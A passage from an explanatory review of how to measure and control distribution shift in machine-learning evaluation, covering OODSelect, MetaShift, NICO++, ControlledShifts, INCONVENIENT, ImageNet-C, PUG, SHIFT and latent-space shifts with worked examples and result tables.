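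OODSelect starts from a table recording which OOD examples each model classifies correctly. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the search selects example $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $A_s$ be a model's accuracy on the selected examples. For a chosen subset size $S$, the method looks for

$$\min_s \; \text{corr}\left(\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}),\, \Phi^{-1}(A_s)\right) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j s_j = S$$

The correlation is computed across models. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the search lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty for missing the target size, and improves the selection in small steps. The search uses no information about the examples' content.

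Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset. The table gives the largest subset they reported with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses ranks instead of accuracies, so a few unusual models have less influence. VLCS combines photographs from four older collections, and Terra Incognita is the small camera-trap dataset.

| Dataset | Largest subset | Share of OOD examples | Pearson, all examples | Pearson, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
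|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

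The X-ray models were trained on four collections to detect abnormal findings and tested on a fifth. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. The correlation between accuracy in the two settings is only moderate for a subset that large, but for a subset of 40,000 X-rays, or 56% of the total, it was −0.97, so the models' ranking was almost completely reversed.

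The Camelyon17 results do not cover the official test hospital. Hospitals 4 and 5 in this study have 129,838 and 146,722 patches, many more than the official validation and test hospitals. This and the choice of models may partly explain why the full sets show such high correlations, while Miller and colleagues found no clear line.

### Could the search find such subsets by chance?

A search through tens of thousands of examples might find a negative correlation by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose the search settings and the last 20% to calculate the final correlations. The pattern therefore also holds for models that played no part in the selection.

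Those models could still be closely related to the ones used in the search. In a further check on the X-rays, the researchers excluded from the final test any family of networks used in the search. The correlation weakened but remained negative. Separately selected subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than random selections would.

Random subsets of the X-rays had about the same positive correlation as the full set, but this is a weak comparison because it involves no search. Running OODSelect on ID test images would be more informative, since any large subset it found there could not be due to the shift. New X-rays from the test hospital would also help, because the held-out models were tested on the same images that the search had selected.

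Rank correlation supports the result on most datasets, but at the sizes in the table it is positive for Camelyon17's hospital 5 and for PACS. A few unusual models may therefore explain the negative Pearson correlations on those two.

Wrong labels are a more specific worry. If a patch of healthy tissue is labelled "tumour", a better model is more likely to answer "healthy", which counts as an error. A subset with many such patches would therefore favour worse models, even without any spurious correlation. The X-ray collections followed different annotation guidelines, which could have the same effect.

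Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compared their subsets with the examples that models most often got wrong, which should include many mislabelled ones. The correlation was 0.84 for the 55,000 hardest X-rays and −0.46 for the OODSelect subset, so general difficulty doesn't explain the subset's negative correlation. The check is less convincing on VLCS, where the correlation was −0.23 for the 800 hardest images and −0.33 for the selected ones, a difference well within the uncertainty. At hospital 5, some smaller sets of hard patches also had clearly negative correlations, as we would expect if mislabelling were the cause.

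Vision-language models provide some indirect evidence against mislabelling as the main cause. When these models were tested without fine-tuning on the ID data, those that did better on ID examples also did better on the selected ones, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If wrong labels were the main cause, the better models should have scored lower on the selected examples here too. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against treating this result as evidence of robustness, because the models may have seen the public datasets during pretraining.

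The common features of the selected examples are harder to identify. In Terra Incognita, the selected examples include partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the excluded ones are more like the training images. Among the selected X-rays, 68% had a label for certain conditions of the lung lining, a real but modest difference from the 61% in the full test set. Automatic descriptions were unreliable. For example, one described the ordinary photographs in VLCS as "x-ray or radiographic". Choosing the images furthest from the training data, as measured by CLIP's features, did not reveal the negative correlations either.

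The size of a subset can also exaggerate the problem. Suppose model A has higher ID accuracy than model B, but on 1,000 X-rays A scores 40% and B scores 60%. Add 9,000 X-rays that both classify correctly, and the scores become 94% and 96%. B still leads on a subset ten times as large, although their accuracy differs only on the first 1,000 images. The 77% in the table is therefore not the share of patients for whom better ID models are more likely to be wrong. A strong negative correlation can also occur when the loss of accuracy is small.

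There is strong evidence, especially for the X-rays and CivilComments, that an average can hide groups of examples on which the ranking of models reverses. The evidence on how often spurious correlations are the cause is weaker. In the conference abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different examples, which fits these results better than the "is often" in another version.

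### Using the line when the shift is fixed

A rising line on FMoW is a good reason to choose the model with the highest ID accuracy for images like those in the test set. It does not show that the model avoids shortcuts or that the choice is right for every group of images. Evaluators who have metadata, such as patients' conditions or camera type, can draw a separate plot for each group.

Miller and colleagues suggest that if accuracy under one shift rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, a linear relationship is likely under similar shifts too. For example, they found good linear fits between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on several other collections of photographs. But an evaluator has to know which shifts are similar, and adding fog or noise to the same CIFAR-10 images gave very different fits, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 for fog and 0.44 for noise.

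The slope can also change with the degree of shift, as in the coloured-digit example. Someone evaluating models on a real hospital dataset sees the equivalent of one row of that table, usually without knowing which row.

If evaluators can set the strength of the spurious link, they can look for the point where the ranking of models changes. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) lets them do this for provenance shift, in which the link between an example's source and its label changes. Across five training runs, ID worst-group accuracy did not predict OOD worst-group accuracy well. Five runs that differ only in their random seeds are too few to rule out a linear relationship across more varied models. But OOD worst-group accuracy closely followed the parameter that sets the degree of shift, so a user who can estimate that parameter for future data has a better basis for predicting accuracy than the ID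 score alone.

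## Varying the shift by re-splitting and mixing real data

An evaluator can set the degree of some shifts by choosing which real examples go into the training set, without altering any images. Unlike blending two test sets, this requires at least one training run for each degree of shift tested.

### Adding a few examples of the missing condition

The broadest experiment of this kind comes from a DeepMind team, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They describe each image by its label $y$ and one other attribute $a$, such as the hospital. They assume that images with the same label and attribute follow the same distribution in training and testing, so a shift changes only how common each combination is. The frequency of a label is

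$$p(y) = \sum_a p(y \mid a)\,p(a)$$

and they define three shifts by changing one factor or the other:

- **Spurious correlation** changes $p(y \mid a)$. The attribute predicts the label in training but not in the test.
- **Low-data drift** changes $p(a)$. Some values of the attribute are rare in training.
- **Unseen data shift** is the extreme case of low-data drift, where some values never occur in training.

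In the test set, the attribute carries no information about the label and all its values are equally common. To set the degree of a spurious correlation, Wiles and colleagues take a training set in which attribute and label always go together, then add $N$ images from data without the link. With two equally common labels and two hospitals, about half of the added images break the link. If the original set has $M$ images, the share of exceptions is

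$$\frac{N}{2(M+N)}$$

Adding 10 images to the original 10,000 makes the share 0.05%, and adding 1,000 makes it 4.5%. At least one image has to be added, because otherwise nothing in the data would show whether the task is to recognise tumours or hospitals. For low-data drift, $N$ is the number of training images with the rare attribute values, and it is zero for unseen data shift.

The study used four datasets of simple objects, such as coloured shapes or toys, and two datasets from WILDS, Camelyon17 and iWildCam. For spurious correlation and low-data drift, Wiles and colleagues replaced the official WILDS splits with random ones that had no unseen hospitals or cameras. In the correlated part of Camelyon17, each hospital supplied either only tumour patches or only normal ones. In iWildCam, they paired each species with the location where it appeared most often.

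These are subpopulation shifts, so the results can't be compared with official WILDS scores. Only the unseen data shift keeps the official split. Its test images on these two datasets therefore differ from those used for the low-data curve, so it is not simply the $N = 0$ end of that curve.

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, including different networks, data augmentation, pretraining and domain generalization methods. No method was best throughout:

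| Shift | Best on average over the six datasets |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN, which redraws training images with a different attribute |
| Low-data drift | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data shift | Pretraining on ImageNet and standard ImageNet augmentation |

These averages are a poor guide to the WILDS tasks because four of the six datasets are much simpler. Under unseen data shift, augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, and a vision transformer or a small fully connected network did best on iWildCam. Pretraining, the most reliable method overall, often did not help on either. Domain generalization methods were rarely much better than simple augmentation, which agrees with earlier results from DomainBed and WILDS. The baseline in these comparisons was stronger than plain ERM because it sampled rare combinations more often during training.

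On Camelyon17, Wiles and colleagues found that random colour changes lowered accuracy, while Gao and colleagues did well by varying the stain colours. The results may differ because Wiles and colleagues used a general-purpose colour operation that did not target the stains.

The choice of label mattered too. On one dataset of coloured shapes, the methods performed differently when they had to recognise shapes in an unseen colour, but all were almost perfect at recognising colours on an unseen shape. The shift was equally extreme in both tests, since each used a colour or shape that was missing from training.

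### Ordering photographs by their context

Counting exceptions works when the attribute has a few clear values. But photographs of dogs can have hundreds of contexts, and it isn't obvious how different a photograph of a dog on a boat is from one of a dog beside a shelf. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) calculates distances between contexts from the objects that people have tagged in each photograph. It uses Visual Genome, a collection of about 100,000 tagged images, to form 12,868 sets, each showing one class in one context, such as "cat with sink".

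Two sets $X$ and $Y$ are similar if they share many photographs:

$$\text{overlap}(X, Y) = \frac{|X \cap Y|}{\min(|X|, |Y|)}$$

If 40 cat photographs contain a sink, 30 contain a tap and 24 contain both, the overlap is 24/30, or 0.8. Liang and Zou link sets that overlap by at least 0.1 and position the sets so that strongly linked ones are close together. The distance $d$ between two sets is the straight-line distance between their positions. Unlike the accuracy of a domain classifier, $d$ can still measure how far apart two sets are when they share no photographs, because it depends on the sets that link them.

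For the accuracy curves, Liang and Zou kept the test set fixed and moved the training data away from it. In one task, a model had to tell cats from dogs, and the test set was 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. The cats in the training set were always on sofas and beds. The dogs in the training set appeared with cabinets and beds, then bags and boxes, then benches and bikes, and finally boats and surfboards. The training set always had 400 images.

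The table shows ERM's accuracy on this task and three similar ones, with the distance between the training and test contexts in brackets.

| Test photographs | Nearest | Second | Third | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs with shelves | 84.4 (0.44) | 60.5 (0.71) | 35.7 (1.12) | 24.0 (1.43) |
| Trucks with aeroplanes | 95.0 (0.81) | 86.3 (1.20) | 70.2 (1.42) | 60.9 (1.52) |
| Horses with barns | 96.4 (0.44) | 82.1 (0.63) | 79.3 (0.89) | 72.9 (1.44) |
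| Cups with coffee | 88.8 (0.16) | 76.8 (0.47) | 40.1 (1.03) | 27.6 (1.31) |

Accuracy falls at every step in all four tasks. Harder test images can't explain the drop, because the test photographs never change. However, the distances are only useful as a ranking within a task: at a distance of about 1.43, the model recognised 24.0% of the dogs but 72.9% of the horses.

The dog score of 24.0% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model called most of these dogs cats. This is probably because the training cats were all indoors while the training dogs were with boats and surfboards, which made an indoor background a cue for "cat". Moving the dogs' context away from shelves therefore also strengthened a spurious correlation, and the curve combines the effects of the change in context and the stronger correlation.

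ERM had the highest accuracy at the smallest distance in every task. At the largest distance, the most accurate method was IRM for dogs and cups, Group DRO for trucks, and CDANN, a relative of DANN, for horses. ERM thus appears to lose its lead as the shift grows, but the evidence on dogs is weak. At the smallest distance, ERM classified only about one more dog photograph correctly than Group DRO. At the largest, IRM led ERM by 10.1 points, and the standard error from having only 129 test images is up to about 5.6 points.

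Liang and Zou also varied the mix of their training data, which was 1,700 photographs in which most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, by changing the share of exceptions. When that share fell from 12% to 6%, ERM's accuracy on the worst of the four groups went from 71.5% to 70.1%. At 1%, or 17 photographs, it fell to 56.2%. Comparing only the first two levels would have suggested that the model barely depended on the exceptions.

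### Choosing which contexts to withhold

MetaShift depends on the tags in an existing collection. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) instead built *NICO++* by searching the internet for the combinations of object and context they wanted, such as "dog sitting on grass". Two annotators had to approve each photograph. The dataset has about 232,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object. Each kind appears in ten contexts shared by all of them and ten more of its own.

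Evaluators adjust the shift by choosing which contexts to train on. Zhang and colleagues sorted the common contexts into three clusters, for location, background and time, and designed two levels of shift. They took test contexts from different clusters for the harder level and only from the time cluster, which includes seasons and lighting, for the easier one. They also tried choosing test contexts at random.

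The next table compares ERM with an "oracle" model trained on other photographs from the test contexts. The difference between them is close to the target drop described earlier.

| Test contexts | ERM | Oracle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different clusters: sand, winter, outdoor, dark | 77.5 | 85.6 | 8.1 |
| One cluster: autumn, winter, dim, dark | 79.2 | 86.3 | 7.1 |
| Random choice: rock, indoor, outdoor, dim | 72.8 | 82.7 | 9.9 |

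Which contexts an evaluator withholds can matter more than how many clusters they come from. The random choice of contexts produced a larger drop from the oracle's score to ERM's than either planned level did. Most of that drop came from the indoor photographs, where ERM scored 58.2% and the oracle 79.1%, and NICO++ has no measured distance that would have predicted this. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more varied test contexts are harder, but the drops at the two planned levels differ by only one point.

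Evaluators can also use the dataset to change the type of shift. In one setting, a context can appear with one object in training and a different object in the test, which creates spurious correlations. A second setting prevents this for the most common training contexts. ERM scored 10.4 points below the oracle in the first setting and 8.2 points below it in the second.

The first version of the dataset came closer to a continuous scale of shift. *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (2019) varied the number of training contexts and the share of images from the dominant one, while keeping the network and training set size fixed.

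### Withholding one end of a scale

If examples have a numerical property, an evaluator can sort them by it and withhold one end for testing. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this method with two functions. A characterization function $c$ describes each example, for instance by a number, and a splitting function $f$ uses that description to assign the example to training or testing. The evaluator can change the type of shift by changing $c$ and the choice of withheld examples by changing $f$.

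They applied the recipe to about 45,000 driving scenarios from Waymo's public data. The models had to predict where road users would move next. Each split used 70% of the scenarios for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, on three axes:

- **Background agents:** the number of nearby road users that human annotators had judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour. The test set is the 15% of scenarios with the most.
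- **Safety relevance:** a score for how much potential danger the car has to anticipate. The test set is again the top 15%.
- **Road layout:** a numerical summary of the road network. Navarro and colleagues grouped similar layouts and withheld the most clearly separated groups, which were mostly long, straight roads.

The main measure is final displacement error, the distance between the predicted and actual end positions, for the best of six predictions. The table shows how much this error rose from validation to test. The middle columns show averages across five models. The last column shows the simplest of the five, which uses only the car's past movement and has no information about the map or other road users.

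| Axis | Displacement error | Collision rate | Displacement error, simplest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform split) | +0.6% | −0.2% | +1.2% |
| Background agents | +21.1% | −21.9% | +12.3% |
| Safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% | +3.0% |
| Road layout | +13.0% | −5.4% | −4.6% |

The uniform split, an ordinary random division, causes almost no increase, so the larger increases come from how the scenarios were chosen. But as with simple subtraction on WILDS, the test scenarios may also be harder for any model.

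The simplest model helps to separate the two. On the road-layout axis, its error fell by 4.6%, suggesting that the withheld roads were easier. The other four models did 7.6% to 36.6% worse there, which is good evidence that they had learned something about complex roads that did not carry over to straight ones. On the background-agent axis, the simplest model's error rose by 12.3% even though it receives no information about other road users, so the crowded scenarios were probably harder for reasons other than the crowd.

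The background-agent test also goes beyond re-splitting. Navarro and colleagues selected the most crowded scenarios and then removed the background agents, because a good model's predictions should not depend on irrelevant road users. The 21.1% increase therefore reflects both the choice of scenarios and this edit. The removal may also explain part of the fall in collisions, since fewer road users were left to hit.

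A model whose error rises only slightly under shift can still be inaccurate. On the safety axis, the simplest model's error rose by only 3.0%, but it reached 11.3 metres, compared with 2.4 metres for the best model. Navarro and colleagues therefore score each model on both its accuracy relative to the simplest model and its stability relative to its own performance under a uniform split. The two scores ranked the models in nearly opposite orders. Each model was trained only once per split, so small differences in either score could be due to chance.

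ControlledShifts gives evaluators control over the type of shift, but each axis has only one threshold and one test set, which isn't enough for an accuracy curve. The first two axes could support one with little extra work. The withheld 15% is about 6,750 scenarios. An evaluator could divide them into three bands of about 2,250, from least to most extreme, and test the same model on each. The road layouts can't be ordered this way because the method sorts them into groups.

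### Selecting a biased training sample

Unlike the driving benchmark, which makes the test set unusual, *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) makes the training set unusual and keeps the test set representative. This imitates training on a convenience sample, such as patients from the one hospital that was easiest to recruit from. The study used 200 tabular datasets, where each row is a case and each column a feature.

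They set aside half the rows for testing and fit a linear model to the other half. This gives each feature a coefficient, which records how strongly the feature raises or lowers the prediction. They then look for a subset of the training rows in which a chosen coefficient is larger, smaller or reversed. To find one, they score each row $i$ by

$$s_i = (y_i - \hat{p}_i)\,x_{ij}\,w_j$$

where $y_i$ is the true label, $\hat{p}_i$ the model's predicted probability, $x_{ij}$ the value of the chosen feature and $w_j$ the direction of the desired change. With several chosen features, they add up the scores.

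Suppose smoking raises the predicted risk of a disease from 0.2 to 0.7, and we want to reverse that link. Code smokers as 1, non-smokers as −1 and the direction as −1. The scores are then:

| Person | Score |
|---|---|
| Non-smoker with the disease | 0.8 |
| Smoker without the disease | 0.7 |
| Non-smoker without the disease | −0.2 |
| Smoker with the disease | −0.3 |

The procedure starts with the highest-scoring rows, which are the sick non-smokers and healthy smokers, and refits the linear model. If the coefficient hasn't changed enough, it adds the next rows and refits again. If it runs out of rows, it discards the attempt. Every row is real, but the combination might never arise in practice.

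Rezaeimanesh and colleagues produced about 15,500 biased training sets this way and tested standard methods for tabular data on them. On classification tasks, AUROC fell by an average of 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the method. On regression tasks, $R^2$, the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains, fell by an average of 0.35 to 0.45. These averages overstate the typical effect because the benchmark excludes any biased set that lowered the score by less than 0.1.

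Three settings are meant to control the severity, and two of them worked in a closer study of 27 datasets:

- **The minimum share of rows** in the starting subset. Smaller shares caused larger losses for every method. At a share of 10%, $R^2$ fell by 0.09 to 0.23.
- **The importance of the chosen feature**, measured by its correlation with the outcome. Distorting the most important features cost 0.18 to 0.29 in $R^2$, and distorting the least important cost less than 0.07.
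- **The size of the change in the coefficient.** Losses did not rise consistently with this setting. For classification, amplifying a coefficient more had no clear effect.

The first setting also changes how much training data is available, so part of its effect may come from smaller samples. Comparing each biased subset with a random subset of the same size would separate the effect of the bias from that of sample size.

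The third setting probably failed because the procedure changes other coefficients along with the chosen one. On classification tasks, the typical change in the other coefficients was slightly larger than their original size. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the shifts are realistic, since real sampling bias rarely affects one feature alone. Their interpretation is reasonable, but these additional changes also make the nominal size of the change a poor measure of the degree of shift.

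Validation data can't reveal the problem, because it comes from the same biased sample. Methods such as IRM don't help either, because the false relationship would probably hold however the biased sample was divided into domains. Correcting the problem requires information from outside the data. In one test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 read the distorted coefficients and named the five features it found most suspicious. Its picks included 37.4% of the five features whose coefficients had changed most, compared with 16.8% for random guessing.

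### A procedure for re-splitting a dataset

An evaluator with labelled data and some record of where it came from can combine the best parts of these designs:

1. Choose one property to vary, such as the date, the camera, a measured stain colour or the share of night-time photographs.
2. Set aside a test set first and keep it fixed. Keep all patches from a slide, or all frames from a burst, on the same side of the split, and include every class.
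3. Build training sets at four or more levels of the property, from close to the test data to far from it. Give them the same number of examples and the same mix of classes.
4. Tabulate the other recorded properties at each level, and match them where there is enough data.
5. Train several models per level, each on a fresh random draw. Choose their settings without using the test labels.
6. Train one further model on data like the test set, of the same size, to show how much accuracy the shift costs.

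Keeping the training sets the same size can mean discarding most of the data. Suppose a researcher has 20,000 daytime and 2,000 night-time photographs left after setting aside the test set. A training set that is half night-time can have at most 4,000 photographs, so the training sets for every other mix must also be cut to 4,000. All the models will then be weaker than one trained on everything, and the curve may have a different shape for models trained on more data. If the sizes differ, the curve combines the effect of the shift with the effect of training set size.

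Data is usually scarcest at the extremes. In the cat and dog mixture, the 1% level depended on 17 photographs, and a different 17 might have given a noticeably different score. Repeating the draw at each level shows how much the score varies, but only if there are enough rare examples to draw from.

Matching also works only for properties that someone recorded. Night-time photographs may show different species than daytime ones and come from different cameras, and balancing the species can leave too few images to balance the cameras. A re-split cannot supply levels missing from the data, such as a stain halfway between those of two hospitals. For those, the evaluator has to alter existing images or generate new ones.

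## Setting the degree with corruptions, rendering and generated images

Evaluators can make their own images when a dataset has none at the degree of shift they need. Image filters give exact control over simple changes such as blur. Rendering software gives exact labels, but someone has to build every object and scene. Image generators offer the widest choice of shifts, though they sometimes change the object along with its surroundings.

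### Damaged photographs: ImageNet-C

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs. It applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, at five levels each, which gives 75 damaged copies of every photograph. As with the noisy digits, each level uses the same originals and keeps their labels. Networks under test should not have trained on these corruptions, so the benchmark includes four others for tuning.

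The same level does more harm for some corruptions than for others. Fog, for example, hides objects more often than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the tested network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on undamaged photographs. Let $A_{s,c}$ and $A_{\text{clean}}$ be the same quantities for AlexNet. The two scores are

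$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{s,c}} \qquad\qquad \text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (A_{s,c} - A_{\text{clean}})}$$

Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's average error rate to 80% and ResNet-50's to 64%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 64/80, or 80%. On uncorrupted photographs the two networks have error rates of 43.5% and 23.9%, so the corruption added 36.5 points for AlexNet and 40.1 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 still makes fewer mistakes on the corrupted photographs, but its error rate rose more than AlexNet's, so its relative score is 40.1/36.5, or 110%.

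The real results show the same pattern. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 76.7% and a relative corruption error of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet came from higher accuracy on uncorrupted images.

Both scores add up the five levels, but anyone can plot the levels separately. *CNS-Bench* did this with seven levels of contrast and found that the networks' ranking by accuracy loss changed from level to level.

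Some levels of the scale may not be usable. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, which covers driving scenes, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) use only level 3 because they consider level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. If people can't recognise the object at level 5 either, low accuracy there is not evidence of poor robustness. Testing a few people at each level would show where the usable range ends.

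### Rendered animals and streets

*PUG* (2023) uses Unreal Engine, software for making video games, to change an animal's background or the angle it is seen from, which a filter applied to a photograph can't do. One of its image sets contains 215,040 images, one for every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations. The same digital elephant appears in every scene, so if a classifier recognises it on a road but not in a museum, the background is the cause. NICO++ can't support that conclusion, because its photographs of different contexts also show different animals.

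Another PUG set has 88,328 rendered images from 151 ImageNet classes and changes one factor at a time. It includes seven object sizes and seven light intensities. Both factors have a natural order, so accuracy could be plotted against each, but the main results only give averages over the levels. A Swin transformer had the best averages for both, with 52.9% across the sizes and 19.1% across the light intensities, compared with 83.6% on ImageNet's photographs.

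These drops can't be attributed to size or light alone, because the network was trained on photographs and tested on renderings. Comparing light levels within the renderings would remove most of that problem.

*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) renders city streets with a driving simulator that lets the evaluator set the rain, fog, cloud, time of day and amount of traffic. The conditions stay fixed in 4,250 of the driving sequences and change gradually in another 600, for example from day to night and back. The simulator labels all 2.5 million frames automatically.

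The table shows results for models trained only on clear daytime scenes. Segmentation means assigning a category such as "road" to every pixel, and detection means drawing boxes around objects. Higher scores are better for both.

| Test conditions | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Partly cloudy | 79.3 | 47.4 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Rain | 54.6 | 41.3 |
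| Fog | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 |
| Night | 42.8 | 15.4 |

Rain lowers segmentation accuracy more than fog does, but fog lowers detection accuracy far more than rain does. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone which weather is the larger shift. The simulator has a numerical severity for each condition, but Sun and colleagues grouped the severities under labels such as "foggy" to match the real driving dataset BDD100K, so the table doesn't show how accuracy changes with severity.

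Intermediate degrees of shift can also help with training. Sun and colleagues adapted the segmentation model to rain using unlabelled images. Adapting directly to rainy scenes raised the score from 54.6 to 61.0, and going through intermediate steps raised it to 64.9. But for fog, direct adaptation lowered the score from 62.4 to 59.1, and gradual adaptation lowered it to 57.3.

### Does robustness to synthetic shifts carry over to real ones?

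The main objection to all these tests is that a model can do well on artificial noise or fog and still fail on real data. The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions.

Taori and colleagues first controlled for ordinary accuracy by measuring how far each model lies above the line that standard models follow, as in the accuracy-on-the-line plots. They call this distance effective robustness.

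They then compared effective robustness on corrupted photographs with that on ImageNet-V2, the newer test set made to resemble ImageNet. Among models with special robustness training or extra training data, the correlation was only 0.24. It was −0.05 when tiny changes designed to fool a network replaced the corruptions. Several models were far above the line on corrupted photographs but had almost no advantage on ImageNet-V2. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several of the natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

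This is strong evidence against using an average over corruptions as a general measure of robustness, but weaker evidence against a specific test, such as using artificial snow to test a system that will operate in real snow. ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary photographs, so there was little reason to expect resistance to noise or fog to help with it. Taori and colleagues also found that some corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than others, though none was consistently good.

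Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argue in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that the choice of corruptions matters. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, grouping two together if training on one also makes a network robust to the other. They then built thousands of small benchmarks from these categories and checked how well each predicted the accuracy 21 models lost on five natural test sets.

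Benchmarks with six corruptions from two categories had an average correlation of 0.668 with the natural losses. The average rose to 0.716 with one corruption from each of the six categories, and to 0.748 with three from each. ImageNet-C and a related benchmark had correlations of 0.702 and 0.650. On ImageNet-V2 alone, though, those two did better than the new benchmarks, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

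These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 above, but Laugros and colleagues calculated them from plain accuracy loss, without subtracting what ordinary accuracy predicts. They state that their models have similar ordinary accuracy, yet these range from ResNet-18 to a very large network pretrained on extra data. Part of the correlation could therefore come from better models losing less on every test.

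A closer match between the artificial and real shift gives a fairer test. Agnihotri and colleagues took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, and tested them on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images. They also tested the models on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken in bad weather and at night. The table gives the correlation between the models' scores on the two tests.

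| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The models ranked in roughly the same order on artificial snow as on real snow, even though the two look quite different to people. Artificial frost predicted the ranking on real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption isn't necessarily the best guide to the condition it is named after. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the overall result as proof that corruptions are a reliable proxy. That claim is too strong, because the raw scores also reflect each model's general quality.

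A correlation across models also doesn't convert one scale into the other. Even with a correlation of 0.867 for snow, we can't tell how many centimetres of real snow correspond to severity 3. The conversion requires real photographs at several known degrees of shift, the data that were missing in the first place.

Sun and colleagues found that several detection and segmentation methods kept roughly the same ranking and pattern of loss on SHIFT's simulated driving scenes and BDD100K's real ones. They say the same of calibration error, but their figures support this less well. The table compares the calibration error of one network's ordinary confidence with that of two methods that average many predictions. Lower values are better.

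| Method | Rain, SHIFT | Rain, BDD100K | All shifts, SHIFT | All shifts, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 64.3 | 7.7 | 45.2 | 18.4 |
| Random parts of the network switched off | 10.0 | 11.4 | 19.7 | 18.1 |
| Several networks | 8.9 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

The three methods rank in the same order on both datasets when averaged over all shifts, but the best and worst differ by less than one point on the real photographs. The order reverses completely in rain, and also reverses in fog. An engineer who relied on the simulator would conclude that ordinary confidence is useless in rain, but it had the lowest error on the real photographs taken in rain.

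### Moving through a generator's latent space: Control+Shift

Friedman and Chowers wanted images that look real and a shift whose size they could set. Their method, Control+Shift, uses an image generator that turns a class, such as "dog", and a long list of random numbers into a picture. The list is called a latent code, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. A small change in the code makes a small change in the picture. The method works as follows:

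1. Choose a region of the latent space for training and another region, partly overlapping it, for testing.
2. Draw random codes from each region and generate an image from each code.
3. Train a classifier on the images from the training region.
4. Test it on images from the test region.
5. Move or enlarge the test region and test the same classifier again.

Let $S_{\text{train}}$ and $S_{\text{shift}}$ be the two regions, with bars marking their size. The intensity of the shift is

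$$I = 1 - \frac{|S_{\text{train}} \cap S_{\text{shift}}|}{|S_{\text{shift}}|}$$

The intensity of the shift is the share of the test region that lies outside the training region. In a simple example, the training codes fill half of a sphere, and the test region is that half rotated by 45 degrees. A rotation of 180 degrees would remove all the overlap, so 45 degrees removes a quarter of it, and the intensity is 0.25. At 90 degrees it is 0.5.

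Friedman and Chowers call this an overlap shift. They also built two others:

- **Extend shift:** the training region is again half of the sphere, but the test region grows outwards from it instead of turning. When it covers the whole sphere, half of it is new, so the intensity can't exceed 0.5.
- **Truncation shift:** the training codes stay close to the centre of the latent space, and the test codes spread further out.

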